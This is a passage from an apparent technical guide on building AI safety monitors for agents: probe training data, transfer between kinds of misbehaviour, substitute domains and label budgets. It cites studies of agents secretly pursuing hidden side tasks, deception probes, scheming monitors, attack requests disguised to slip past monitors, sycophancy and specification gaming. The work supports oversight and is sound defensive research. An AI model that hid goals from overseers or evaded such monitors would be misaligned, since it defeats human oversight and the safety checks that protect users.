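An experiment on earthquake detection separates these two effects. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, trained neural networks to find weak seismic signals in noise, using groups of simulated signals with different characteristics. They sampled the groups either uniformly or with more weight on unusual groups, which made the training data more varied. With the more varied sampling, accuracy fell on simulated tests, where the favored groups happened to be unlike the test signals, but rose on real earthquake recordings, where the favored groups happened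 to be more similar to the test signals. This is another distant analogy, but it suggests that covering more kinds helps by raising the chance that some of the training data resembles what the monitor will meet. Once a developer can see real traffic, labeling examples from it is a more direct way to get that resemblance.

Natarajan and colleagues found similar results for deception probes, which they tested on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single replacement reached 0.72. The average rose to 0.80 when they chose a probe for each dataset from a set that targeted types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. They chose the probes after seeing the results, so 0.80 is an upper limit for this method. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

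Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should decide which types of deception worry them and train a probe for each. But the single probe in their comparison was trained on only one pair of instructions, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on many types of deception at once would do as badly.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes of that broader sort and tested them on a problem close to the company's. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labeled by whether the assistant says something that contradicts what it has been told or plainly knows. They tested the probes on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task alongside the user's. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores when the answer was "No" and when it was "Yes".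 The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detection improved as the number of training transcripts grew. They drew each training set equally from all 28 families, so the result supports adding more transcripts of each kind once the list of kinds is fixed. It doesn't show whether a longer or shorter list would have done better.

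Their method may not suit the company without changes. The agents were explicitly told to carry out the hidden task, so answering "No" contradicted instructions in their own context. An agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread a request tells no such lie for the probe to detect, and most of the incidents the company fears are like this.

### How many examples a concept needs

These studies disagree about the value of depth, perhaps partly because they concern different concepts. Checkervarty held the method fixed and varied the concept. The experiment used 14 test sets containing 6,462 conversations: four sets for high-stakes situations, four for harmful replies and six for instruction-following. Four language models each wrote 600 training conversations per concept and prompt. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these, using eight different random selections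 at each size, and ran the main comparison on probes reading activations from each of four models. Most of the detailed results come from the largest of these models, Gemma 3 27B.

On that model, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 for high-stakes probes and at most 0.06 for harmful-reply probes. For instruction-following probes, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.21, depending on which language model wrote the examples. Two of the four instruction-following curves were still rising at 590 examples.

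To compare curves that end at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples needed for half of the attainable improvement. For example, a curve that starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.9 with an m of 22 reaches 0.7 at 22 examples. When k is 1, three quarters of the gain takes 3m examples, or 66 here, and nine tenths takes 9m, or 198.

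The median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following. The test set accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale), mostly because of the concept it belonged to. The model that wrote the examples, the model the probe read and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. About half of the variation had no simple explanation, and some of that half came from which examples happened to be used for training.

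### The coverage test

Instruction-following might need more examples either because each kind is harder to learn or because examples of one kind help little with the others. To distinguish these explanations, Checkervarty trained probes for each test set on examples of its own kind, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without its own kind.

R is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the kind alone. If a probe gets half of its gain on payments from 10 payment examples but needs 50 examples from a mixture to do the same, R is 5. R is 1 when the kinds are interchangeable. If they don't help each other at all, R equals the number of kinds, K, because only one example in K is useful.

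G is the share of the mixture's gain that remains after removing the target's own kind. A G of 0.95 means the other kinds alone produce 95% of the gain.

T, for transfer, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. It takes the least work of the three to measure, because it requires no learning curves and a developer can compute it on synthetic examples alone.

Checkervarty ran the test on synthetic examples and again on real ones, which came from the same sources as the test sets. The table gives medians, so the columns don't divide exactly. These are new fits on Gemma 3 27B, and the figures for the mixture differ somewhat from the medians of 22 and 164.

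| Concept | Examples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Synthetic | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | Synthetic | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful reply | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | Synthetic | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
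| Instruction-following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

With synthetic examples of the right kind, a probe needs 7 to 11 examples to reach half of its gain, whichever concept it detects. With a mixture of kinds, instruction-following needs about ten times as many examples as the other two concepts, compared with only 1.6 times as many when all the examples are of the right kind. On a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds accounts for 79% of the difference with synthetic examples and 66% with real ones. Checkervarty therefore concludes that the amount of data a concept needs depends mostly on transfer between kinds, not on how difficult each kind is.

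The tenfold difference seems to arise because failures to follow instructions have less in common than high-stakes situations do. The model seems to represent serious consequences similarly in any setting, from surgical notes to tool calls. But a probe trained on real examples of needless refusals was close to chance on every other instruction-following test, presumably because recognizing a refusal doesn't help it spot a reply that contradicts a document. Instruction-following also has six kinds on its list while the others have four, but even with no transfer between kinds, that would require only 1.5 times as many examples.

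Some individual results are odd compared with the medians. For one set of harmful replies, synthetic examples written for that set were worse training data than examples written for the other sets. For one instruction-following set, R was 32, far above the supposed maximum of 6. Single estimates of R can be off by a factor of ten, so only the medians deserve much trust.

### From transfer to a number of labels

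Checkervarty turns T into a forecast of R. When transfer is perfect, T is 1 and R should be 1. When a probe trained on one kind only guesses on the others, T is 0.5 and R should equal the number of kinds. A straight line between these two points gives

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

For instruction-following with synthetic examples, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so the calculated R is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3. The measured value was about 5. For high-stakes situations, K is 4 and T is 0.98, so the calculated R is 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02, or about 1.1. The measured value was 1.2. Multiplying R by the half-gain size for a single kind, which is between 7 and 17 examples, gives the half-gain size for the mixture.

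The line between the two ends may not be straight. On real examples, the forecast was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 test sets, and on synthetic examples for 8 of 13. Most of the misses on synthetic examples were underestimates, so a developer who planned a budget around them would label too few examples. T also ranks concepts much better than it ranks kinds within a concept. Among the six instruction-following sets, T had almost no relation to which sets needed the most examples.

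The evidence behind the formula is also thin because it comes from one author's work on three concepts, so the ranking of concepts rests on three points. All the probes were the same simple linear type and read one layer of each model. For a third of the curves that rose, the plausible range for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. The conversations were at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 800 words), and agent transcripts can be many times longer. Larger probes may also keep benefiting from data well beyond these sizes, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found with up to 153,000 training transcripts. AUROC can also level off while recall at a low false positive rate is still improving. The formula is good for deciding whether a concept needs tens or hundreds of examples, to within a factor of two or three.

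### Where synthetic examples level off

The half-gain size measures how quickly a probe approaches its final level, but that level may be too low. With real examples of the right kind, Checkervarty's curves were approaching an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for all three concepts. With synthetic examples of the right kind, they were approaching about 0.95 on high-stakes situations, 0.96 on harmful replies and 0.84 on instruction-following, and more examples from the same prompt do not close this gap.

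A better prompt sometimes raises the level at which the curve flattens. Checkervarty had a language model read examples from six of the test sets and write five different prompts for each. On one set, the best and worst prompts ended 0.23 AUROC apart. The half-gain size barely changed between prompts that stayed close to the test set. Someone who sees a curve flatten well below the level the monitor needs should therefore rewrite the prompt or buy real examples instead of generating another thousand synthetic ones.

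In small numbers, synthetic examples can be as good as real ones. With 80 examples, high-stakes probes averaged 0.90 when trained on real data and between 0.91 and 0.93 when trained on synthetic data. Real data did better in larger amounts, reaching 0.96 with 590 examples, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for synthetic data. The gap was much wider for instruction-following, where 300 real examples gave 0.97 and 350 synthetic ones gave between 0.68 and 0.90. Real labels seem to help most after the first hundred or so examples, on concepts that transfer poorly.

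This comparison overstates the value of the real examples, because they came from the same sources as the tests and shared their quirks. In one instruction-following set, for instance, all the needless refusals followed a template, which a probe can learn very quickly. Labeled examples from live traffic would be less uniform.

The choice of language model also matters, and no model was best in every case. On instruction-following, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the best probes with 590 examples, but with 80 examples its probes scored 0.08 lower than Llama 3.3's. Combining small sets from all four models raised AUROC on high-stakes situations from 0.84 to 0.94, although the combined set was also larger. On instruction-following, the combined set did worse than Llama's examples alone on four of the six tests.

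Synthetic examples may also be too similar to each other. Tyagi and Heimersheim read through their model-written spam and found that some messages were very similar. They expect the problem to be worse for misbehavior at the limit of a model's abilities, since the model may be unable to write varied examples of it. A set of 100 synthetic transcripts about payments may contain only a few distinct mistakes.

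### A pilot before the main order

The company's concept combines harm with departure from instructions, so its transfer could be anywhere in the range Checkervarty found. A pilot can narrow that range before the company spends most of the $30,000.

First, a language model writes 100 transcripts for each of the six kinds, half of them containing a harmful action nobody asked for. An expert checks five transcripts of each kind, 30 in all, for $3,000. If many of the labels are wrong, the company rewrites the prompts and starts again. Otherwise, it trains one probe on each kind and tests it on the other five. This gives 30 AUROC values, and their median is T.

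| T | R for six kinds | Examples for half of the gain, all kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.2 | 8 to 20 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 21 to 51 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 35 to 85 |

The company should treat its result as optimistic. In the coverage test, T was between 0.11 and 0.21 higher on synthetic examples than on real ones, so a measured T of 0.80 might be 0.60 or 0.70 in practice. Even with T at 0.60, 300 labels would yield about 78% of the attainable gain if the half-gain size is 85 and the curve has a k of 1. If the true half-gain size is three times as large, they would yield only 54%.

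If T were close to 1, the company could put most of its labels on whichever kinds are easiest to collect, and could consider 150 labels each for infrastructure and payments and none for the other four. At a T of about 0.60, that plan would be a mistake, and 50 labels for each of the six kinds would be much safer. In the coverage test, instruction-following probes with a similar T got only about half of their gain on a kind missing from training, even though they had five other kinds to learn from and this plan would provide only two.

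The same curve can be used to estimate the effect of adding a seventh kind. Suppose there is no transfer, k is 1 and each kind has a half-gain size of 17. With 50 labels each, the six kinds get 75% of their attainable gain. Spreading the 300 labels over seven kinds leaves about 43 for each, which lowers the original six to 72% and raises the new one from zero to 72%. If all kinds have the same attainable gain, the average improves as long as the new kind makes up more than about 4% of the cases that matter. With good transfer, the new kind would already get much of its gain from labels on the other six, so the company would have less reason to add it.

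The company cannot use T to learn which of the six kinds need extra labels. It needs real transcripts or, where real harm is too rare, realistic ones from test runs. A first order of 20 expert labels per kind costs $12,000 and takes each kind slightly past the half-gain sizes in the coverage test. The company can then train on part of each batch and test on the rest to get a rough idea of which kinds the monitor is still improving on. The remaining $15,000 buys 150 more labels for those kinds.

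## Replacing missing labels with labels from nearby domains

The plan so far assumes that the company can get labeled transcripts of every kind, but for payments that may be impossible. Suppose customers refuse to share financial records, and staging a realistic harmful payment takes so much work that the company can get only 40 labeled payment transcripts. But it could easily get thousands of labeled examples of something similar, such as chats in which a user asks for help with fraud, or coding sessions in which an agent secretly does an extra task. Researchers call the area with plentiful labels the source domain and the area where the classifier must work the target domain.

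### A bound on error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target domain. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates of a classifier h on the target and the source. D is the distance between the domains. Any two classifiers the developer might have trained disagree on some share of source examples and some share of target examples, and D is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. λ is the sum of the source and target errors of the best shared classifier, the one for which that sum is lowest.

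The bound holds because h can be wrong on the target only where the best shared classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most D more often than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus D, plus the shared classifier's errors on both domains.

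If the source error is 5%, D is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%. More source labels can lower only the source error.

A developer can estimate the distance without target labels by training a classifier to tell unlabeled source examples from unlabeled target examples. If the classifier misclassifies a share e of each group, the estimated distance is 1 − 2e. An error of 40% gives a distance of 0.2. An error of 5% gives 0.9, which makes the bound too loose to be useful as a number. The estimate is never larger than D, so the true bound may be even looser.

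The estimate is more useful for ranking substitutes. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods to recognize favorable reviews of clothing. Classifiers trained on sources that were easier to tell apart from clothing reviews had higher error. But domains that are easy to tell apart can still transfer fairly well, as the prompt datasets in Fomin's study did. Many of the features that distinguish two datasets have nothing to do with danger.

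### When the labels mean something else

Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of those would not need substitutes from a nearby domain. They ignore λ for product reviews because words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a shirt.

Developers of safety monitors can't assume that different datasets define their labels the same way. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes probes trained on WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless text, and tested on other collections. The probes caught most of the harmful cases but also flagged many harmless ones, which the paper attributes mainly to the datasets defining "harmful" differently. The company would have this problem with fraud chats, because the labels on those chats record whether the user wants something harmful, whereas the company's labels record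 whether the agent did something harmful that the user did not want.

Transfer can also fail when a good shared classifier exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true from false statements of five types: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one type worked well on the others, but AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match what the user believes. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. So λ was small, but labels from the other domains were not enough to find the classifier that worked everywhere. In a case like this, adding a few target labels to the training data could help a lot.

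Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the similarity between a probe trained on the source and one trained on the target. Their measure amounts to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target examples. The target probe was nearly always right, so any probe that agreed with it would also do well. This makes the accuracy of the prediction less surprising. The measure also requires a good target probe, which the company doesn't have.

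### How much weight to give a few target labels

With a few target labels and many source labels, a developer can train on both and count target mistakes more heavily. Ben-David and colleagues minimize α times the error on the target labels plus 1 − α times the error on the source labels. For m_T target labels and m_S source labels, the bound is lowest at

α = m_T/(m_T + m_S) × (1 + m_S / √(N(m_T + m_S) − m_T m_S)),

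where N is d/(D + λ)² and d is the VC dimension from the earlier learning bounds. Once there are N target labels, α is 1 and the developer should ignore the source entirely. More source labels can't remove the error that comes from the difference between the domains, and by then the target labels do better alone.

In an illustration based on the Amazon reviews, d is 1,601 and D + λ is 0.715, so N is about 3,130. With 3,000 source labels, each target label should count about twice as much as a source label if there are 40 target labels, and almost four times as much if there are 1,500. These weights come from a loose bound, so they are only starting points, but 40 target labels are far too few to justify discarding labels from a reasonable substitute domain.

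### Film reviews, chemicals and cyberattacks

Martin and Roger (2026) used five datasets to test substitutes for missing labels on a task close to the company's. Their study, *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, came from Anthropic's fellowship program.

| Dataset | Examples | What the label records | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25,000 | Whether the review is favorable | Training |
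| Chemical harm | 50,000 | Whether the user wants help causing harm with chemicals | Training |
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | Whether the user wants help causing harm with computers | Training |
| Agent transcripts | 4,000 | Whether the agent does a dangerous task nobody asked for | Training and testing, in different environments |
| Hidden reasoning | 1,500 | Whether the model secretly works on a math problem while answering a biology question | Testing |

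They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 language models to read a question and an example, then answer 1 or 0. For each test, they replaced the training question with one that fit the new task.

Training on cyber harm improved performance on agent transcripts 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. For example, if training on agent transcripts had raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.90, training on cyber harm would have raised it to 0.85. Chemical harm and film reviews transferred less well. Cyber harm was the closest of the three to the agent transcripts, presumably because the agents were doing computer work and their unrequested tasks often involved security.

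On the hidden reasoning dataset, training on film reviews helped surprisingly much, which Martin and Roger attribute partly to the untrained model's very poorly calibrated scores there. Practice at giving yes-or-no verdicts may have helped regardless of the subject. If a substitute dataset improves a monitor, the developer should therefore check whether an unrelated dataset would have improved it just as much.

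Martin and Roger also added cyber examples to a fixed training set of about 3,000 agent transcripts. Performance on agent transcripts and hidden reasoning was still improving when there were roughly 42,000 cyber examples, 14 times the number of agent transcripts. If the company added 42,000 substitute examples to its 40 payment transcripts, the ratio would be over 1,000 to 1, far higher than any they tried.

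The cyber dataset needed no human labels. A language model wrote conversations from a written policy, using combinations of 10 user personas and 200 scenarios, and a stronger model graded the results. Of 53,333 conversations, 46,623 passed the filter. Making a substitute like this takes computing time rather than expert labeling, so the company could try one without using any of its 300 expert labels.

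Training only on one-word answers about cyber harm also helped the smallest model when it reasoned before answering, raising its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94. This suggests a way to use unlabeled target examples. Martin and Roger had a model label examples after reasoning about them, trained it to give those labels immediately, and repeated the cycle five times. The resulting model did nearly as well as one trained on the true labels. A company with plenty of unlabeled payment transcripts could try this before looking for a substitute domain, although repeating the cycle probably wouldn't correct errors the model makes consistently.

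The study covers few tasks and mostly one family of models. Its results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the model. Martin and Roger chose the learning rate using labeled agent transcripts. A developer with no target labels would have to guess it and might see less transfer.

### Answering the old question

Training on one classification task caused two kinds of failure. In the first, which Martin and Roger call overflow, a model trained to flag cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though it was still asked only about cyberattacks. Almost everything harmful in its training data was a cyberattack, so flagging anything harmful worked almost as well in training as flagging only cyberattacks.

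The other failure is sticking, in which the model ignores a change in the question. Martin and Roger trained the model on cyber harm, then showed it similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes to the harmful ones, though it had answered correctly before training. The agent transcripts did not cause this problem, apparently because they looked different enough from the cyber conversations. A substitute whose examples closely resemble the target's may therefore carry an extra risk, because the model is more likely to keep answering the old question.

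Training the model on ordinary instructions afterward largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. The order matters because each classification example has a one-token answer, while the instruction examples had answers of about 4,000 tokens. In one experiment, there were 3,000 classification tokens and 800 million instruction tokens, and shuffling the two together mostly erased the effect of the classification training. Doing all the classification training first preserved the effect, as did multiplying the weight of the classification examples by 125.

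This remedy doesn't work for an activation probe because a probe doesn't use a written question. A probe trained on fraud chats will keep detecting what the fraud labels recorded. The company would have to relabel the chats by its own definition or choose another substitute.

### What the Gemini probes were trained and tested on

Another option is to redesign the monitor, as Kramár and colleagues did with their Gemini probes for cyberattack requests. They kept several types of prompt out of training.

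| Type of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless look-alikes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack requests spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless look-alikes over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts containing an attack request | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | No | Yes |

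The validation set was used to choose each monitor's threshold and the best of 100 training runs. The training, validation and test sets differed even where all three included the same type of prompt. Ordinary prompts in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the validation and test sets came from another. The validation set had no coding prompts, while the test set had only coding prompts. Two further test sets contained attack requests disguised to get past the monitor, and every monitor missed some of them.

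Cybersecurity experts wrote or selected the short look-alikes and labeled them. These look-alikes include requests to explain how a famous data breach happened, to check code for weaknesses, and to help with exercises on a security-training site. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of the look-alikes. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the look-alikes. A test on ordinary traffic alone would have made the language model seem less prone to false alarms than the probe.

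### Changing the design instead of the data

The redesigned probe mentioned earlier caught nearly all the attack requests in long prompts without the expense of training on long prompts, because it combines its scores differently. The long prompts could be about a million tokens long, so a request of 100 tokens might make up only one ten-thousandth of the text. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of these requests. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others but still averages over the whole prompt, so a million tokens of harmless code can outweigh the request. The redesigned probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a harmful passage gets about the same score however much text surrounds it.

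Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by inserting labeled short requests into large collections of code, so each prompt already had a label. The main difficulty in training on long prompts was computation rather than labeling, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The company could lengthen its own transcripts by adding routine steps around a labeled harmful action, provided those steps didn't change whether the action was authorized.

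Taking the highest score gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm on longer prompts. One variant caught every long attack request but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, while the selected design flagged 1.2%. Kramár and colleagues could tell the two designs apart only because they had labeled long prompts for testing. A better design can replace training labels from a domain, but the developer still needs labels from that domain for testing.

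Even after the redesign, the selected probe missed 26% of attack requests spread over several turns, compared with 9% of short ones. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so adding more might help. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which needs no training examples, still missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks, which suggests that some are simply hard to detect.

Redesign is most promising when the developer can say exactly how the domains differ and why the difference shouldn't affect the verdict. For example, changing how a probe averages its scores may help it handle longer prompts, but it won't help the probe identify which payments a user has authorized.

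General-purpose changes to probe design and training have helped much less. *Latent Undertow* (2026) compares five probe designs on 29 datasets, leaving each dataset out of training in turn. The best design averaged an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 when training and test examples came from the same datasets. Performance depended far more on which dataset was left out than on the design, and on some datasets all five designs failed badly. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and training the classifier to ignore which dataset an example came from, but none closed the gap.

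### Success on distant subjects can mislead

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early test of this kind of generalization. They trained reward models, which judge which of two responses better follows an instruction, on one set of instructions and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of sets. Some models transferred well. One trained only to judge answers to Python programming problems picked the better answer to 84% of questions about US history.

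Clymer and colleagues then built tests in which following the instruction conflicted with a trait that usually accompanies it. Some instructions asked for wrong answers, and the models still preferred accurate ones. Others told the responder not to do something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it, and the models often preferred the disobedient response. They had apparently learned to favor responses that resemble ordinary helpful text, which is usually the right choice in both programming and history. Larger models generalized better to distant subjects but did no better on these conflict tests. On 6 of the 15 hardest pairs, even the best training method performed about as well as guessing, or worse.

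That method was simpler than ordinary fine-tuning. It averages the activations for good responses and for bad ones, then scores a new response by where its activations fall along the line between the two averages. When the training and test data came from the same set, its accuracy was 86%, compared with 94% for fine-tuning. On the 15 hard pairs, it improved on an untrained model by 12 points out of a possible 48, while fine-tuning improved on it by 4.

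*Geometry-Lite* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety probes on nine language models. Probes based on class averages were weaker than optimized probes on familiar benchmarks, but both had an AUROC of 0.889 when the test benchmark was left out of training. Class-average probes take almost no extra work, so a developer relying on labels from a nearby domain should at least try them.

Some probes lose far more accuracy on unfamiliar data than Fomin's did. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that detect malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

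Giving the monitor a written policy does not solve the problem either. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small safety classifier whose score on one benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3 after training on examples with policies from the same benchmark. Its scores on two other benchmarks, which use different formats, barely changed. The paper's main method trains on the same case in several formats. The company could imitate this cheaply by having a language model rewrite a labeled coding session as another kind of record.

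Adding more substitute data may also stop helping. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), the source of Martin and Roger's agent transcripts, found that monitors developed only on synthetic transcripts could detect agents secretly pursuing their own goals. But two ways of generating the transcripts led to similar performance ceilings, possibly because the monitors see only the agent's text. These monitors missed some harmful actions that were presented as an agent being too helpful, and many of the accidents the company fears would look the same way.

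### Testing a substitute with 40 labels

The company has two possible substitutes for payment labels, the fraud chats and the coding sessions with secret extra tasks. Its planned first order already includes 20 payment labels, and another 20 would cost $2,000 of the $15,000 it has left for training. Of the 40 payment transcripts, it should aim for 20 harmful and 20 harmless, with about half of the harmless ones being look-alikes, such as a session in which the user asks the agent to pay a fraud investigator.

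Before any training, an expert can relabel ten examples from each candidate according to the company's definition, for another $2,000. Ten examples can reveal only a large mismatch, but the fraud chats have one. In most of the chats labeled harmful, the assistant did what the user asked, so they are harmless by the company's definition. This rules out using the fraud chats to train a probe unless the company relabels them. A fine-tuned language model might still benefit from them, since Martin and Roger's cyber data had the same mismatch.

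The company can then put both candidates into the same layout as its payment transcripts and, for each candidate, train a classifier to distinguish it from unlabeled payment transcripts. This costs almost nothing, and the candidate that is harder to distinguish is the closer one. If a classifier succeeds only because of an irrelevant detail, such as a file path that appears in every coding session, the company can remove the detail and try again.

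Next the company trains four versions of the monitor. One uses only labels from the other five kinds of transcript. Each of the others adds either the fraud chats, the coding sessions or an unrelated dataset such as film reviews. The company then scores all four on the same 40 payment transcripts. A substitute is useful only if the monitor trained with it beats both the version with no additions and the one with film reviews. The company can do most of this on a small language model, since Clymer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the patterns of successes and failures in models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters.

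With forty transcripts, the company can detect only large differences between monitors. If the true AUROC is 0.80, a sample of 20 harmful and 20 harmless transcripts could easily give anything from 0.66 to 0.94. Comparing monitors on the same transcripts helps somewhat, but a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 would still be weak evidence of improvement, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.90 would be strong evidence. The company should also check the look-alikes separately. If a substitute improves overall AUROC but the monitor scores most of the look-alikes as dangerous, it has probably learned to recognize the topic.

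If a candidate passes, the company can test whether to train on the payment labels too. It splits the 40 transcripts into five groups of eight, trains on the substitute plus four of the groups, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every group. Running the same procedure without the substitute shows whether the substitute still helps once the monitor has real payment examples. The company can try counting each payment label once, twice or four times, but should choose a higher weight only if the improvement is large. It needs different transcripts for the final test because it used these 40 to make its choices.

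If neither candidate passes, more substitute data is unlikely to help. Payments are 1% of traffic, so the company could require a person to approve every payment until it has enough real examples to train on.

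## Choosing easy cases, hard cases or a range

With its first order, the company buys 20 expert labels for each kind of transcript, but it still has to choose whether the experts label blatant cases of each kind, borderline ones or a mixture. Published advice ranges from training on easy examples to training on only the hardest tenth. Researchers disagree partly because they use "hard" to mean different things.

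### Three meanings of "hard"

A transcript can be hard to label, meaning a person needs expertise or a lot of time to reach the right verdict and may still get it wrong. It can be hard for the monitor, meaning the monitor tends to misclassify it. The misbehavior in it can also be subtle, because the agent departs only slightly from what the user wanted or hides what it is doing.

The cases that are hard for people to label are often not the ones that are hard for a monitor. If an agent runs a command with an obscure option that deletes backups, a generalist may need an expert to explain it, while a language model trained on the manual recognizes it immediately. If an agent pays an invoice that the user asked it only to check, anyone who reads the request can label the transcript, but a monitor that has mostly seen authorized payments may miss the problem. And if a company stages a leak by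 telling an agent to hide a customer list in a routine backup, the label costs nothing, however well the agent hides the list, because the company gave the instruction.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared how hard people and language models find the same benchmark questions. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no relation to difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and model difficulty on a set of competition mathematics problems. (A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on grade-school word problems but −0.08 on the competition problems.

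Subtlety is also an unreliable guide to what monitors miss. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples in three categories, ordered from open to subtle. The most open category is violations of safety rules or permissions. Next is sycophancy and bias, where a cue in the prompt pulls a model toward a wrong answer. The subtlest is specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task. Monitors missed sycophancy and bias most often, although Yang and colleagues had expected specification gaming to be the hardest to detect. Open violations were the easiest to detect, and specification gaming fell in between.

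### What easy examples can teach

The best-known case for easy examples comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They measured difficulty mostly from a person's side, using school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and similar signs. They then asked how much of the benefit of training on hard questions a model could get from easy ones. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

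SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

The supervision gap recovered is the share of the accuracy gain from training on hard questions that a model also gets from training on easy ones. Accuracy is always measured on hard test questions. If a model scores 50% with no training examples, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the supervision gap recovered is 8/10, or 80%.

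With only eight or ten easy examples in its prompt, Meta's Llama 2 70B recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on grade-school science, high-school and college science, general-knowledge trivia and arithmetic word problems. Hase and colleagues think that so few examples can't have taught the model much new science and instead drew out knowledge it already had.

Some of these percentages are very uncertain because the measure divides by the accuracy gained from hard training, which can be small. If hard training adds only two points, an error of one point in the easy-trained model's measured accuracy changes the result by 50 percentage points. The estimate for the trivia questions was 72%, with a 95% interval from below zero to above 160%. The estimate for grade-school science sorted by grade was much more certain, at 96% give or take 10 points.

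Hase and colleagues also trained linear probes, the closest thing in their study to an activation probe, on the assumption that one hard label costs as much as two easy ones. For the same money, easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. In another test, hard labels cost the same as easy ones but were wrong twice as often. On the college science questions, easy labels worked better once 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic for specialist material. Hase and colleagues cite a set of graduate-level science questions that experts answer correctly at most 72% of the time.

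The advantage shrinks as the training questions get further from the test. On college questions, prompts with eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the supervision gap, while prompts with third-grade science examples recovered 57%. Third-grade questions were still surprisingly useful, but eighth-grade questions were the better choice for a developer who could get them.

### Difficulty as models experience it

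Kordi and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion after measuring difficulty with item response theory, a method that testing organizations use to compare exam questions. They treated language models as the students. The method gives each model j an ability θ_j and each question i a difficulty β_i, and assumes that

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i))).

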